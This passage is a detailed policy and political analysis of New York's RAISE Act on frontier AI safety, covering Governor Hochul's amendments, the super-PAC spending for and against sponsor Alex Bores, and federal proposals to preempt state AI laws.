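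Companies like Newlab seem to exist. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which was thought to be training large models without earning revenue. A lack of customers does not make a developer's model less dangerous. MultiState concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is true as long as those developers also have large revenues. Even then, the heavier duties can start late because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If Newlab's revenue passed $500 million in 2027, its heavier duties would begin in 2028.

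Both the June text and the final law cover Bigco. If its only frontier model had cost $70 million to train, the final law would still cover it, but the June text would not have. Replacing the spending test with a revenue test therefore exempted some companies and brought in others.

Distillco has no duties under any of the three texts. But after 15 models at $8 million each, its $120 million in spending would have exceeded the June text's threshold and given it full duties under that text.

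One of Lapowsky's sources, with DeepSeek in mind, complained that Hochul's rewrite "let China off the hook" by dropping the distillation rule. But the rule would have applied to DeepSeek only if the company had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, including distilled ones.

### Stronger than California, weaker than June

The sponsors treated the result as a victory. Bores said it had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country.

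Bores was right that New York went beyond SB 53. Besides the deadline, the penalties and the office, New York requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to help pay for the office. It also gives the state more control over when developers submit summaries of internal risks, which are normally due every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

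Gounardes' claim is more debatable. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks and requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. The RAISE Act does neither. Bores' office told MultiState that existing New York labour law already covered most, if not all, of the original whistleblower section. But that law does not require an anonymous reporting channel designed for AI risks. Unlike California, New York also exempts academic research at its universities.

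Hochul's amendments did weaken the bill compared with the June text. She removed the ban on unsafe releases, cut maximum penalties by 90 percent and, in most cases, excused developers from reporting dangerous events until someone had been hurt. The sponsors mostly won on deadlines and administration.

The San Francisco Public Press wrote that the two states' laws have nearly the same regulatory effect. That may be true at first, but the DFS office can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting and publication requirements. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such general power. New York's office could therefore require more disclosure than California does, although it probably could not bring back the deployment ban without a new statute.

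### Why Hochul weakened the bill

Hochul's stated reason, that the bill lacked specificity, fits some of the changes. The final law lists ten subjects that a safety plan must cover, while the June text often asked for "reasonable" protections. A company can also look up its revenue more easily than it can estimate the market price of its computing. But Hochul could have fixed the vagueness by defining "unreasonable risk" instead of removing the ban that depended on it. Her reason doesn't account for the lower fines either, since a $30 million fine is as specific as a $1 million one.

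Industry lobbying explains more of the pattern. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) found that Hochul's draft would remove key provisions the industry opposed. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that Bores blamed pressure from large technology companies. Gounardes said he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendments. The sponsors had an interest in blaming their opponents, but the lobbying contracts and advertising records support their claim that the industry's campaign was substantial.

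The evidence about campaign money is weaker. The San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that Hochul raised money in San Francisco with help from Samuels and the investor Ron Conway, a major backer of the super PAC. But supporters of the bill gave her money too. Bores co-hosted an October fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions. One of Lapowsky's sources thought the super PAC had "scared her", but described this as a gut reaction.

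Lobbying also does not explain why Hochul's first draft followed SB 53 more closely than Tech:NYC wanted. According to Lapowsky's sources, the group had told lawmakers that it preferred some of RAISE's language to SB 53's, but the draft ignored those preferences. That suggests Hochul herself wanted California's text, which another Democratic governor had signed and the companies were already preparing to comply with. According to Gounardes, Hochul's office insisted on following California, and the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise.

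The text of California's SB 53 was partly a product of lobbying. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed third-party audits after technology lobbyists objected. One of those amendments limited the duty to report stolen weights to cases of death or injury. Hochul copied it, so concessions the industry had won in California entered New York law regardless of what its lobbyists achieved in Albany.

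It is hard to say how much SB 53 or the lobbying would have changed the bill alone. Without SB 53, Hochul would have had no ready-made replacement and might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. She might also have seen less need to replace the bill if there had been no lobbying.

Federal pressure probably mattered less. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws two days after Hochul sent her draft, although he had announced it beforehand. The final deal came after the order and was stronger than her opening offer. Hochul also cited the lack of federal rules as a reason for signing.

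There is no evidence that Hochul weakened the bill because she preferred child-safety measures. The closest is a statement during the stalemate, when her spokesperson said New York was leading with laws "to protect children, families, and consumers". The spokesperson did not suggest that such laws should replace RAISE or that Hochul wanted anything for children in return for signing it. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), parents' groups asked her to sign the bill.

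There was also no obvious child-safety bill to trade for the RAISE Act in December. MultiState's list of the ten AI laws New York enacted in 2025 includes two clearly connected to child safety, the law on AI companions and a ban on sexual deepfakes of children, and both were part of the state budget. The list would not show a private promise about a later bill. But when Gounardes explained in January why he had lost important provisions, he blamed venture capital and the governor's attachment to California's law, and did not mention any child-safety bill.

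## The super-PAC campaign against Alex Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future campaigned against the RAISE bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, while most of the bill's opponents tried to stop or change the bill itself. The group picked Bores as its first target in November 2025, about a month before Hochul signed the bill (Bellan, 2025, *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and the group spent about $8 million against him before he lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

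The result came too late to affect the RAISE Act, since Hochul had signed the last amendments in March, but it could still affect later bills. A legislator who watched Bores lose might decide not to sponsor a frontier safety bill, or might write a children's chatbot bill instead because it would have fewer wealthy opponents. A tally of bills would then seem to show child-safety politics displacing frontier safety, even though industry money had caused the change.

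### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, run the group.

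Vlasto had been the spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future follows the same plan. Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, supporting friendly candidates in both parties and attacking a few unfriendly ones. Congress later passed a major stablecoin law that the industry wanted.

The network has three other parts. Think Big spends on Democratic races and American Mission on Republican ones. Build American AI, a nonprofit, runs issue ads and does not have to disclose its donors. Brockman and his wife contributed $25 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on The Intercept's analysis of federal filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of that year,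 but the main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed only $50.3 million raised directly.

Think Big, which paid for the attacks on Bores, gets most of its money from Leading the Future, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future gave it $10 million between April and June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Few viewers would have known from the name "Think Big" on an advertisement that AI investors had paid for it.

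### Why the group chose Bores

Newsday (2026) reported that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Bores, by contrast, had gotten a state bill through the New York legislature. When the group targeted him, the June text was the only version of that bill. CNBC found that the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for a tougher law than the one Hochul signed.

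Leading the Future later supported the final RAISE Act, and in July 2026 Vlasto cited that support as evidence that the group did not oppose state laws in general. Its spending to defeat Bores, who wrote the Act, therefore makes more sense as a warning to other politicians than as opposition to the Act.

Adam Kovacevich founded the Chamber of Progress, one of the trade groups that had asked Hochul for a veto. He said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future wanted to warn politicians that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. But Bores says he showed early drafts to the leading AI companies. If he did, consulting the industry was not enough to protect a sponsor who then kept provisions it disliked.

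The race also suited the campaign's purpose. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from New York's 12th congressional district, so no incumbent was running, and the district is so Democratic that the party's primary would effectively decide the seat. With several serious candidates, one could win with well under half the vote, and a small loss of support could change the outcome.

Another candidate, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He did not face the same industry attacks, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. The super PAC evidently cared much more about who had led the push for the bill than about who had voted for it.

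### Attack ads about Palantir

Leading the Future began running attack ads in December 2025, about two months after Bores entered the race. Before the ads appeared, he told Politico (2026) that he was sure the group would not attack him over AI, "because they're in the wrong." He expected it to attack him on an issue that mattered more to voters.

The best-documented ad fits Bores's prediction. In January 2026, Think Big spent $326,000 on a television and digital ad about his work for Palantir, a data company with government contracts, according to City & State New York (2026). Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter claiming the ad made false statements, but Think Big kept running it.

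Bores's past job at Palantir was an obvious weakness in a Democratic primary because the company works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations. Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and says he left because he disagreed with its decision to renew its contract with the agency. Others have given conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputes. The attack was odd coming from this group, since a Palantir co-founder was one of its main donors.

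The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, argues that unpopular industries usually campaign this way. It cites a poll in which 56 percent of respondents had a negative view of AI. It also compares the AI groups to Fairshake, which helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 with ads on unrelated subjects.

An ad about Palantir can turn voters against a candidate and still deter other politicians from regulating AI, as long as those politicians know why the group is attacking him. Leading the Future had announced its reason in November, but this also let journalists tell voters the reason, which they did for months.

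The Verge (2026) estimated in May that the group had spent $2.4 million. By the end of the campaign, it had spent about $8.2 million. If the estimate was right, the group spent roughly 70 percent of its money in the last six weeks.

Bores did not place his first ad in New York until 11 May. A week before the vote, he published an article in The Nation (*Alex Bores*, 2026) under a headline that put Silicon Valley's spending against him at $10 million, somewhat more than the federal filings show. He presented the race as a test that every other politician would watch. This may have helped him raise support, but it also made a defeat more useful to his opponents.

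### Child safety in the campaign

Child safety played only a small part in the race, mostly as something everyone favoured. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from the AI companies on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment," a list that put children first and did not include catastrophic risk. Bores told supporters that he fought to regulate AI for the next generation, including his baby son, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

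There is no sign that Think Big accused Bores of neglecting children or promoted child-safety bills as a better use of a legislator's time. That would have been the clearest way for the campaign to displace frontier safety bills with child-safety ones. CNBC reports that Leading the Future and its main rival agree on the need to protect children online, so a politician who wanted to regulate AI without angering either network could choose that subject. But no legislator is on record as having switched from frontier safety bills to child-safety bills for this reason.

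Bores's account suggests that campaigners for child safety and frontier AI safety worked together on the RAISE Act. He told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that the bill had needed a coalition of 55 organisations, whose concerns ranged from AI policy to chatbots in schools. He said the opposition always came from the same small part of Silicon Valley.

### How much each side spent

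Jobs and Democracy PAC spent heavily to support Bores. It is Public First's super PAC for Democratic races. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. The network, whose nonprofit arm is Public First Action, favours transparency rules for frontier developers and has fought attempts to override state AI laws.

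Newspapers often oversimplified the race as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. Brockman and his wife gave their own money. Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it spend the money on public education about AI policy and not on elections. Scripps News reports that Anthropic provided half of the nonprofit's $80 million, which would be twice the $20 million that Anthropic disclosed.

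Filings show that most of the money for Bores came through two Public First groups. Between April and June, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit, and $3.3 million from Public First's bipartisan super PAC, according to Axios. The total almost exactly matches what the network spent on Bores. The smaller sum came largely from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the bipartisan super PAC. Outsiders cannot trace the larger sum to particular people because Public First Action does not disclose its donors. Anthropic's restricted gift may also have helped indirectly, by paying for educational work that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

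Estimates of the spending for Bores vary. On primary night, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's share at roughly $13 million, and the filings summarised by HR NEWS give $13.2 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* later gave $15 million, which seems to come from the group's own accounts. Those may include costs that the other counts leave out. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers all the super PACs that favour AI safety, not only Public First. Bores also had the support of the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who had committed $3.5 million, and of Guardrails Alliance, a union-backed super PAC, so it is wrong to treat the whole $19 million as Anthropic's money.

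Lasher had a large donor of his own. A super PAC with money from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City and Lasher's former boss, spent $10 million to support him. The totals in circulation differ mainly in whether they count this money and the smaller groups:

| Total | What it counts | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future's network against Bores and Public First's network for him | HR NEWS |
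| $27 million | Leading the Future against Bores and all the pro-safety AI super PACs for him | Rogelberg |
| About $31 million | The two main AI networks and the Bloomberg-backed super PAC | Sum of figures from NOTUS |
| Over $40 million | All outside money in the race | Gioino |

A $26 million total could be a slightly earlier version of the $27 million count, and a $30 million total probably includes the money for Lasher. By any of these counts, the AI groups spent much more to elect Bores than to defeat him.

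### Why Bores lost

With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent, Bores 35 percent and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, 11 percent. West Side Spirit reported 34 percent for Bores. These are early counts, so the certified margin may differ slightly.

Lasher beat Bores by about four points, a margin small enough that $8 million of attack ads could have decided the race. If about one in twenty of Lasher's voters would have chosen Bores without the ads, the two would have been almost level. But nobody has published evidence on how many voters the ads moved, and there are good reasons to think Lasher would have won anyway.

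Lasher was expected to win, according to Rogelberg. Bloomberg and Hochul endorsed him, as did Nadler, his former boss. He campaigned on housing and affordability, which probably mattered more to most voters than AI did. In a national survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other.

The primary also offered voters little choice on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. A voter who cared only about frontier safety could reasonably have chosen either candidate, so Lasher's victory is weak evidence of whether voters wanted frontier safety laws.

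Bores's allies argue that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Fortune (2026) had similarly observed before the vote that Bores entered the race less well known than some of his rivals and became a major contender after Leading the Future began spending.

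The attacks almost certainly made Bores better known, but it is less clear that they won him votes overall. A little-known candidate often polls in single digits early and gains as voters start paying attention. The attacks also brought in millions of dollars from his supporters, whose ads may explain his rise better than sympathy over the attacks does. Leading the Future quite possibly made him a serious candidate in the winter and then lost him some votes in June.

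Calvin also thought it significant that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. When asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would continue to support candidates who wanted a national framework. The group may have known it had not caused the defeat, as Calvin believes, but it might equally have wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

### Whether the defeat frightened other legislators

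Even if the ads didn't change the result, they could have deterred other legislators from sponsoring frontier safety bills. A state legislator considering a run for Congress may be put off just by knowing that such a bill can attract $8 million in attack ads, regardless of exactly why Bores lost.

Deterrence is hard to observe because a legislator who drops an idea before introducing a bill leaves no record, and few politicians would admit that a super PAC had scared them. The politicians who do speak about it are likely the ones who were not afraid.

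Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill HB 286 had failed after the White House opposed it, attacked AI super PACs in his own campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day that Bores lost. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he told Axios. His case shows that a Republican could defy the AI industry and President Trump's administration on this subject and still advance. But he had made his position clear long before June, so his case doesn't show how the New York result affected undecided legislators.

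During the super-PAC campaign against Bores, the New York legislature passed two more technology bills he had co-sponsored. One would impose a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and the other would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. In his concession statement, quoted by WYSU, Bores said the industry had wanted to make people afraid and had instead learned "just how ready people are to push back."

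Leading the Future also did little to make its threat credible to others. By late October it had not spent a comparable amount against any other candidate. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written major state AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in Congress in November with help from Public First. Legislators considering a frontier safety bill could therefore see that Bores had lost narrowly and that two other sponsors of state AI laws had won.

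But all three had a lot of money behind them. Public First will not spend $13 million on every state legislator who is attacked over an AI bill, and a sponsor in a smaller state might reasonably worry about facing attacks without that support. Lasher's success suggests that a cautious legislator could vote for such a bill and let somebody else lead it. If many legislators did the same, frontier safety bills would have plenty of votes but few people willing to write them and fight for their contents.

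No legislator has yet said publicly that they dropped or weakened a frontier safety bill because of what happened to Bores. The closest evidence is the unnamed source's guess that the super PAC had scared Hochul. The timing fits that guess, since she sent her draft about three weeks after the group named its first target.

### The November elections

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won in November, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the numbers. Public First supported 17 candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

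Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates were in safe seats. According to HR NEWS, it had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, with only 31 percent going to competitive races. It lost most of those races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists defeats for Republicans the super PAC had backed in North Carolina, Montana and South Carolina. In South Carolina, two committees supporting the AI industry had together spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

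The candidates the group supported did not always agree with it, either. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democratic beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids."

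Public opinion had meanwhile turned further against the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI money. He has an interest in saying so, but the results give his claim some support.

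But much of that anger was about data centres and their effect on electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin won after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, ran on protecting children online and making schools phone-free. Candidates can do well by opposing the AI industry without promising anything like the RAISE Act.

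Leading the Future also lost funding over the Bores race. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Conway, the only Democrat among its named funders, distanced himself from the group in October and said through a spokesman that he would not give again. The network still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election and intends to spend again in 2028.

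A super PAC may also get what it wants without winning many difficult races. A bill in Congress needs a House majority, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature, so blocking one is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made this point after the election and advised any "failed candidate" who was serious about regulation to build a broad coalition.

### What Bores did next

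On 15 September 2026, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that works with AI advocacy groups Democrats already trust and helps them develop their own policies. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores told Gioino that he could not outspend Leading the Future, so the nonprofit plans to work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states.

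Bores also said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his defeat, and that another 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. This suggests that losing the primary had not led other politicians to avoid him, although the numbers are his own and everyone who had contacted him was a Democrat.

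## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal action also threatened the RAISE Act. Between July 2025 and November 2026, Congress and the Trump administration tried several times to override or discourage state AI laws, and several of their proposals were more lenient toward child-safety laws than toward frontier AI laws. If that difference became law, state legislators who wanted their bills to last would have a good reason to focus on child safety in chatbots rather than on frontier AI risks such as bioweapons.

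### What a president can do without Congress

Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution. But an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and states do not have to obey it. A president can override a state law only by using a power that the Constitution or a statute gives him, and no statute gives him a general power over state AI laws. Four days after Trump signed his order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast.

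The president can use lawsuits and federal grants to put pressure on states over their AI laws. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but the state can keep enforcing it unless the court agrees. Federal agencies can attach conditions to some grants if Congress has allowed them to, but a state that prefers its law can refuse the money. Even without a court ruling, a state may weaken its law to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of a grant.

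### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025, Republicans tried to override state AI laws by putting a 10-year moratorium on them into a federal budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The New York legislature had passed the RAISE bill less than three weeks earlier. Because the moratorium covered AI laws in general, it would have threatened both that bill and New York's new law on AI companions.

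Concern about child safety contributed to the moratorium's defeat. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with an exemption for children's online safety, but she decided the exemption was too weak and turned against the whole provision. Her concern for children therefore helped frontier safety bills. But her later TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*.

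### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains an exemption for child-safety laws, but only in one section:

| Section | What federal officials must do | Child-safety exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | No |
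| 4 | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | No |
| 5 | Deny some broadband money to states on the list, and consider similar conditions on other grants | No |
| 6 | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | No |
| 7 | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state AI laws | No |
| 8 | Draft a federal statute to recommend to Congress | Yes |

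The exemption in section 8 only limits what Trump's advisers may propose to Congress. It does not stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law or the Commerce Department from listing one. It also covers only "otherwise lawful" child-safety laws, so it does not protect a law that a court finds unconstitutional. Futurism argued that the order exposed state child-safety laws to challenge despite the exemption, and the text supports that reading.

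The order's only specific example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and it doesn't mention New York or frontier models. But the Commerce Department's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information, and the RAISE Act consists largely of such requirements. The disclosure standard in section 6 of the order would also overlap with the Act much more than with a typical chatbot law.

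Some supporters of the order would protect both child-safety and transparency laws. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, grouped child safety and transparency as protections that a federal framework should distinguish from "Colorado-style ideological mandates."

At first, the funding threat applies only to money from one broadband programme that states would spend on things other than building networks. But the order also directs every agency to consider whether it can require states to stop enforcing their AI laws, though not repeal them, while they receive a discretionary grant.

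### The White House framework and the FTC's theory

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE amendments. The framework had no legal force, but in it the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, urged Congress not to stop states from applying general child-protection laws to AI. This wording may be narrower than the order's exemption, because it would cover a general ban on exploiting children but might not cover a law written specifically for companion chatbots. The framework would also have platforms check users' ages and reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation.

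The administration had shown its view of frontier laws more clearly in February, when it opposed Utah's bill despite the bill's child protection plan.

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast. Trump's order sets out the reasoning. Federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. If a state makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers, the developer arguably has to deceive its users and so cannot obey both laws, in which case federal law prevails. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, so a court would still have to accept the argument. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

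This theory hardly threatens the RAISE Act, which doesn't regulate what a model tells its users. It is a greater threat to child-safety laws. New York's October 2026 law restricts certain replies to minors, and a company could argue that some of those replies are truthful, though that would be hard to argue about flattery and emotional manipulation.

### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

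The most serious proposals came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws specifically regulating AI model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The largest developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presented these requirements as raising the leading state laws to national standards.

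Readers disagreed about how the draft would affect laws like the RAISE Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three state frontier laws. A critic in the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) thought existing frontier laws would survive, but complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." DLA Piper's reading seems more natural, since the frontier laws regulate companies as developers of models. Many chatbot laws would probably have been safer from preemption because they regulate how a company offers a finished product. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

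Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the House referred it to two committees that day.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. It would leave alone state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by the use of AI, including rules on self-harm content, age verification and parental controls. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws that the sponsors wanted to preempt.

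In exchange, the federal duties would be tougher than New York's in several ways. Large developers would need an annual outside audit, a requirement the RAISE sponsors dropped before the June 2025 vote. Every frontier developer would have to report stolen model weights or loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million, with each day counting as a separate violation.

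On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that would replace section 9 with floor preemption. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain valid, and weaker ones would be overridden. She has not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, the changes would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

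Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves Trahan's chances of getting a federal floor through Congress. But H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends, so a member will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto the bill if it passes.

### What would remain of the RAISE Act

If Congress passed the July text, Bigco, the hypothetical developer with $3 billion in annual revenue, would want to know which New York duties it could ignore.

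Bigco would probably no longer have to publish its safety plan under New York law or send the state summaries of its internal risks. Section 9 covers disclosures to "any State, member of the public, or other person" about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. New York might still be able to require a few basic facts about each model, such as its release date, because section 9 covers information about a model's characteristics only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk.

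The bill would also override New York's incident-reporting duty, because Section 9 covers reports to any government body about safety incidents, including stolen weights and loss of control. Bigco would instead report to the Commerce Department, also within 72 hours. New York's Attorney General could opt in to receive those reports and enforce the federal duties in court, but the bill gives DIGIT no such role.

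Registration is harder to judge. Section 9 mentions it only in the paragraph on outside audits, as one of several approvals that a state may not require in connection with developing or releasing a model. New York could argue that a list of owners and addresses is neither an audit nor a measure against catastrophic risk. Bigco could reply that the bill names registration and sets up its own federal register. Even if New York won, DIGIT could keep its register but could no longer ask the companies on it about their safety practices.

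New York could also argue that duties already in force are not "new" obligations. But section 9 bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and Trahan's summary shows that the sponsors meant to cover the RAISE Act.

The November outline calls for comparing each state duty with its federal counterpart. Trahan has not published new federal duties, so the table uses those in the July text.

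| New York duty | July text | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Preempted | Stands if stricter; New York asks for more detail, but federal rules would set minimum standards |
| Publish a report with each model | Mostly preempted | Probably gives way, as the federal report covers at least as much |
| Send summaries of internal risks | Preempted | Unclear; the federal duty is nearly identical |
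| Report incidents within 72 hours | Preempted | Probably gives way, as the federal list of incidents is broader |
| Register and disclose owners | Arguable | Unclear; the federal duty is very similar |

So the November outline would save only part of the Act. It would mainly let New York add stricter rules later, but it would also preserve the state's duties for companies that face lighter duties under the federal bill. For example, suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains one frontier model and spends $400 million on AI over three years. It would be a large frontier developer under New York's law but not under the federal bill, which requires at least $1 billion in AI spending over that period.

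Much would depend on who decides whether a state law is "more protective" and whether they compare individual duties or entire laws. The RAISE Act has no audit requirement, so it might not count as more protective overall even if some of its duties were stricter.

The July text gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their federal safety plans, but it does not delay preemption. If it became law on 1 March 2027, New York might have to stop enforcing its own safety-plan requirement that day, although the federal plans would not be due until March 2028.

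Under the bill, New York would also have had a better argument for keeping the provision that Hochul removed, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, than for the safety-plan disclosures she kept. Section 9 does not clearly preempt the ban, because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A developer could answer that the ban conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's power to decide when a model is too dangerous. It could also point out that the bill preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they put no duties on developers about releasing models.

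### No known federal lawsuit against a frontier law

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over the RAISE Act or the frontier laws in California and Illinois. Its known challenge to a state AI law was against Colorado's AI Act, which Elon Musk's company xAI had also challenged. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have encouraged Colorado to weaken the law, but Polis had expressed reservations about it when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

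The lack of a suit against New York proves little so far, because the Act has not taken effect. California's SB 53, a very similar law, is better evidence because it has been in force since 1 January 2026 and the department has had most of a year to challenge it.

On 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force that Trump's order created into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body concentrates on foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, but it took over the old task force's staff and open cases. Because it also coordinates civil lawsuits that the department brings itself, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains, it could still sue New York.

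Such a suit would be far from certain to succeed. One objection in the order is that some state laws regulate commerce outside the state, which the RAISE Act does in practice. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that a California pork law was not unconstitutional merely because it affected farmers in other states. The free-speech argument may be stronger. A court would have to decide whether a safety plan is an ordinary business disclosure or an opinion about risk that the state is forcing a company to publish.

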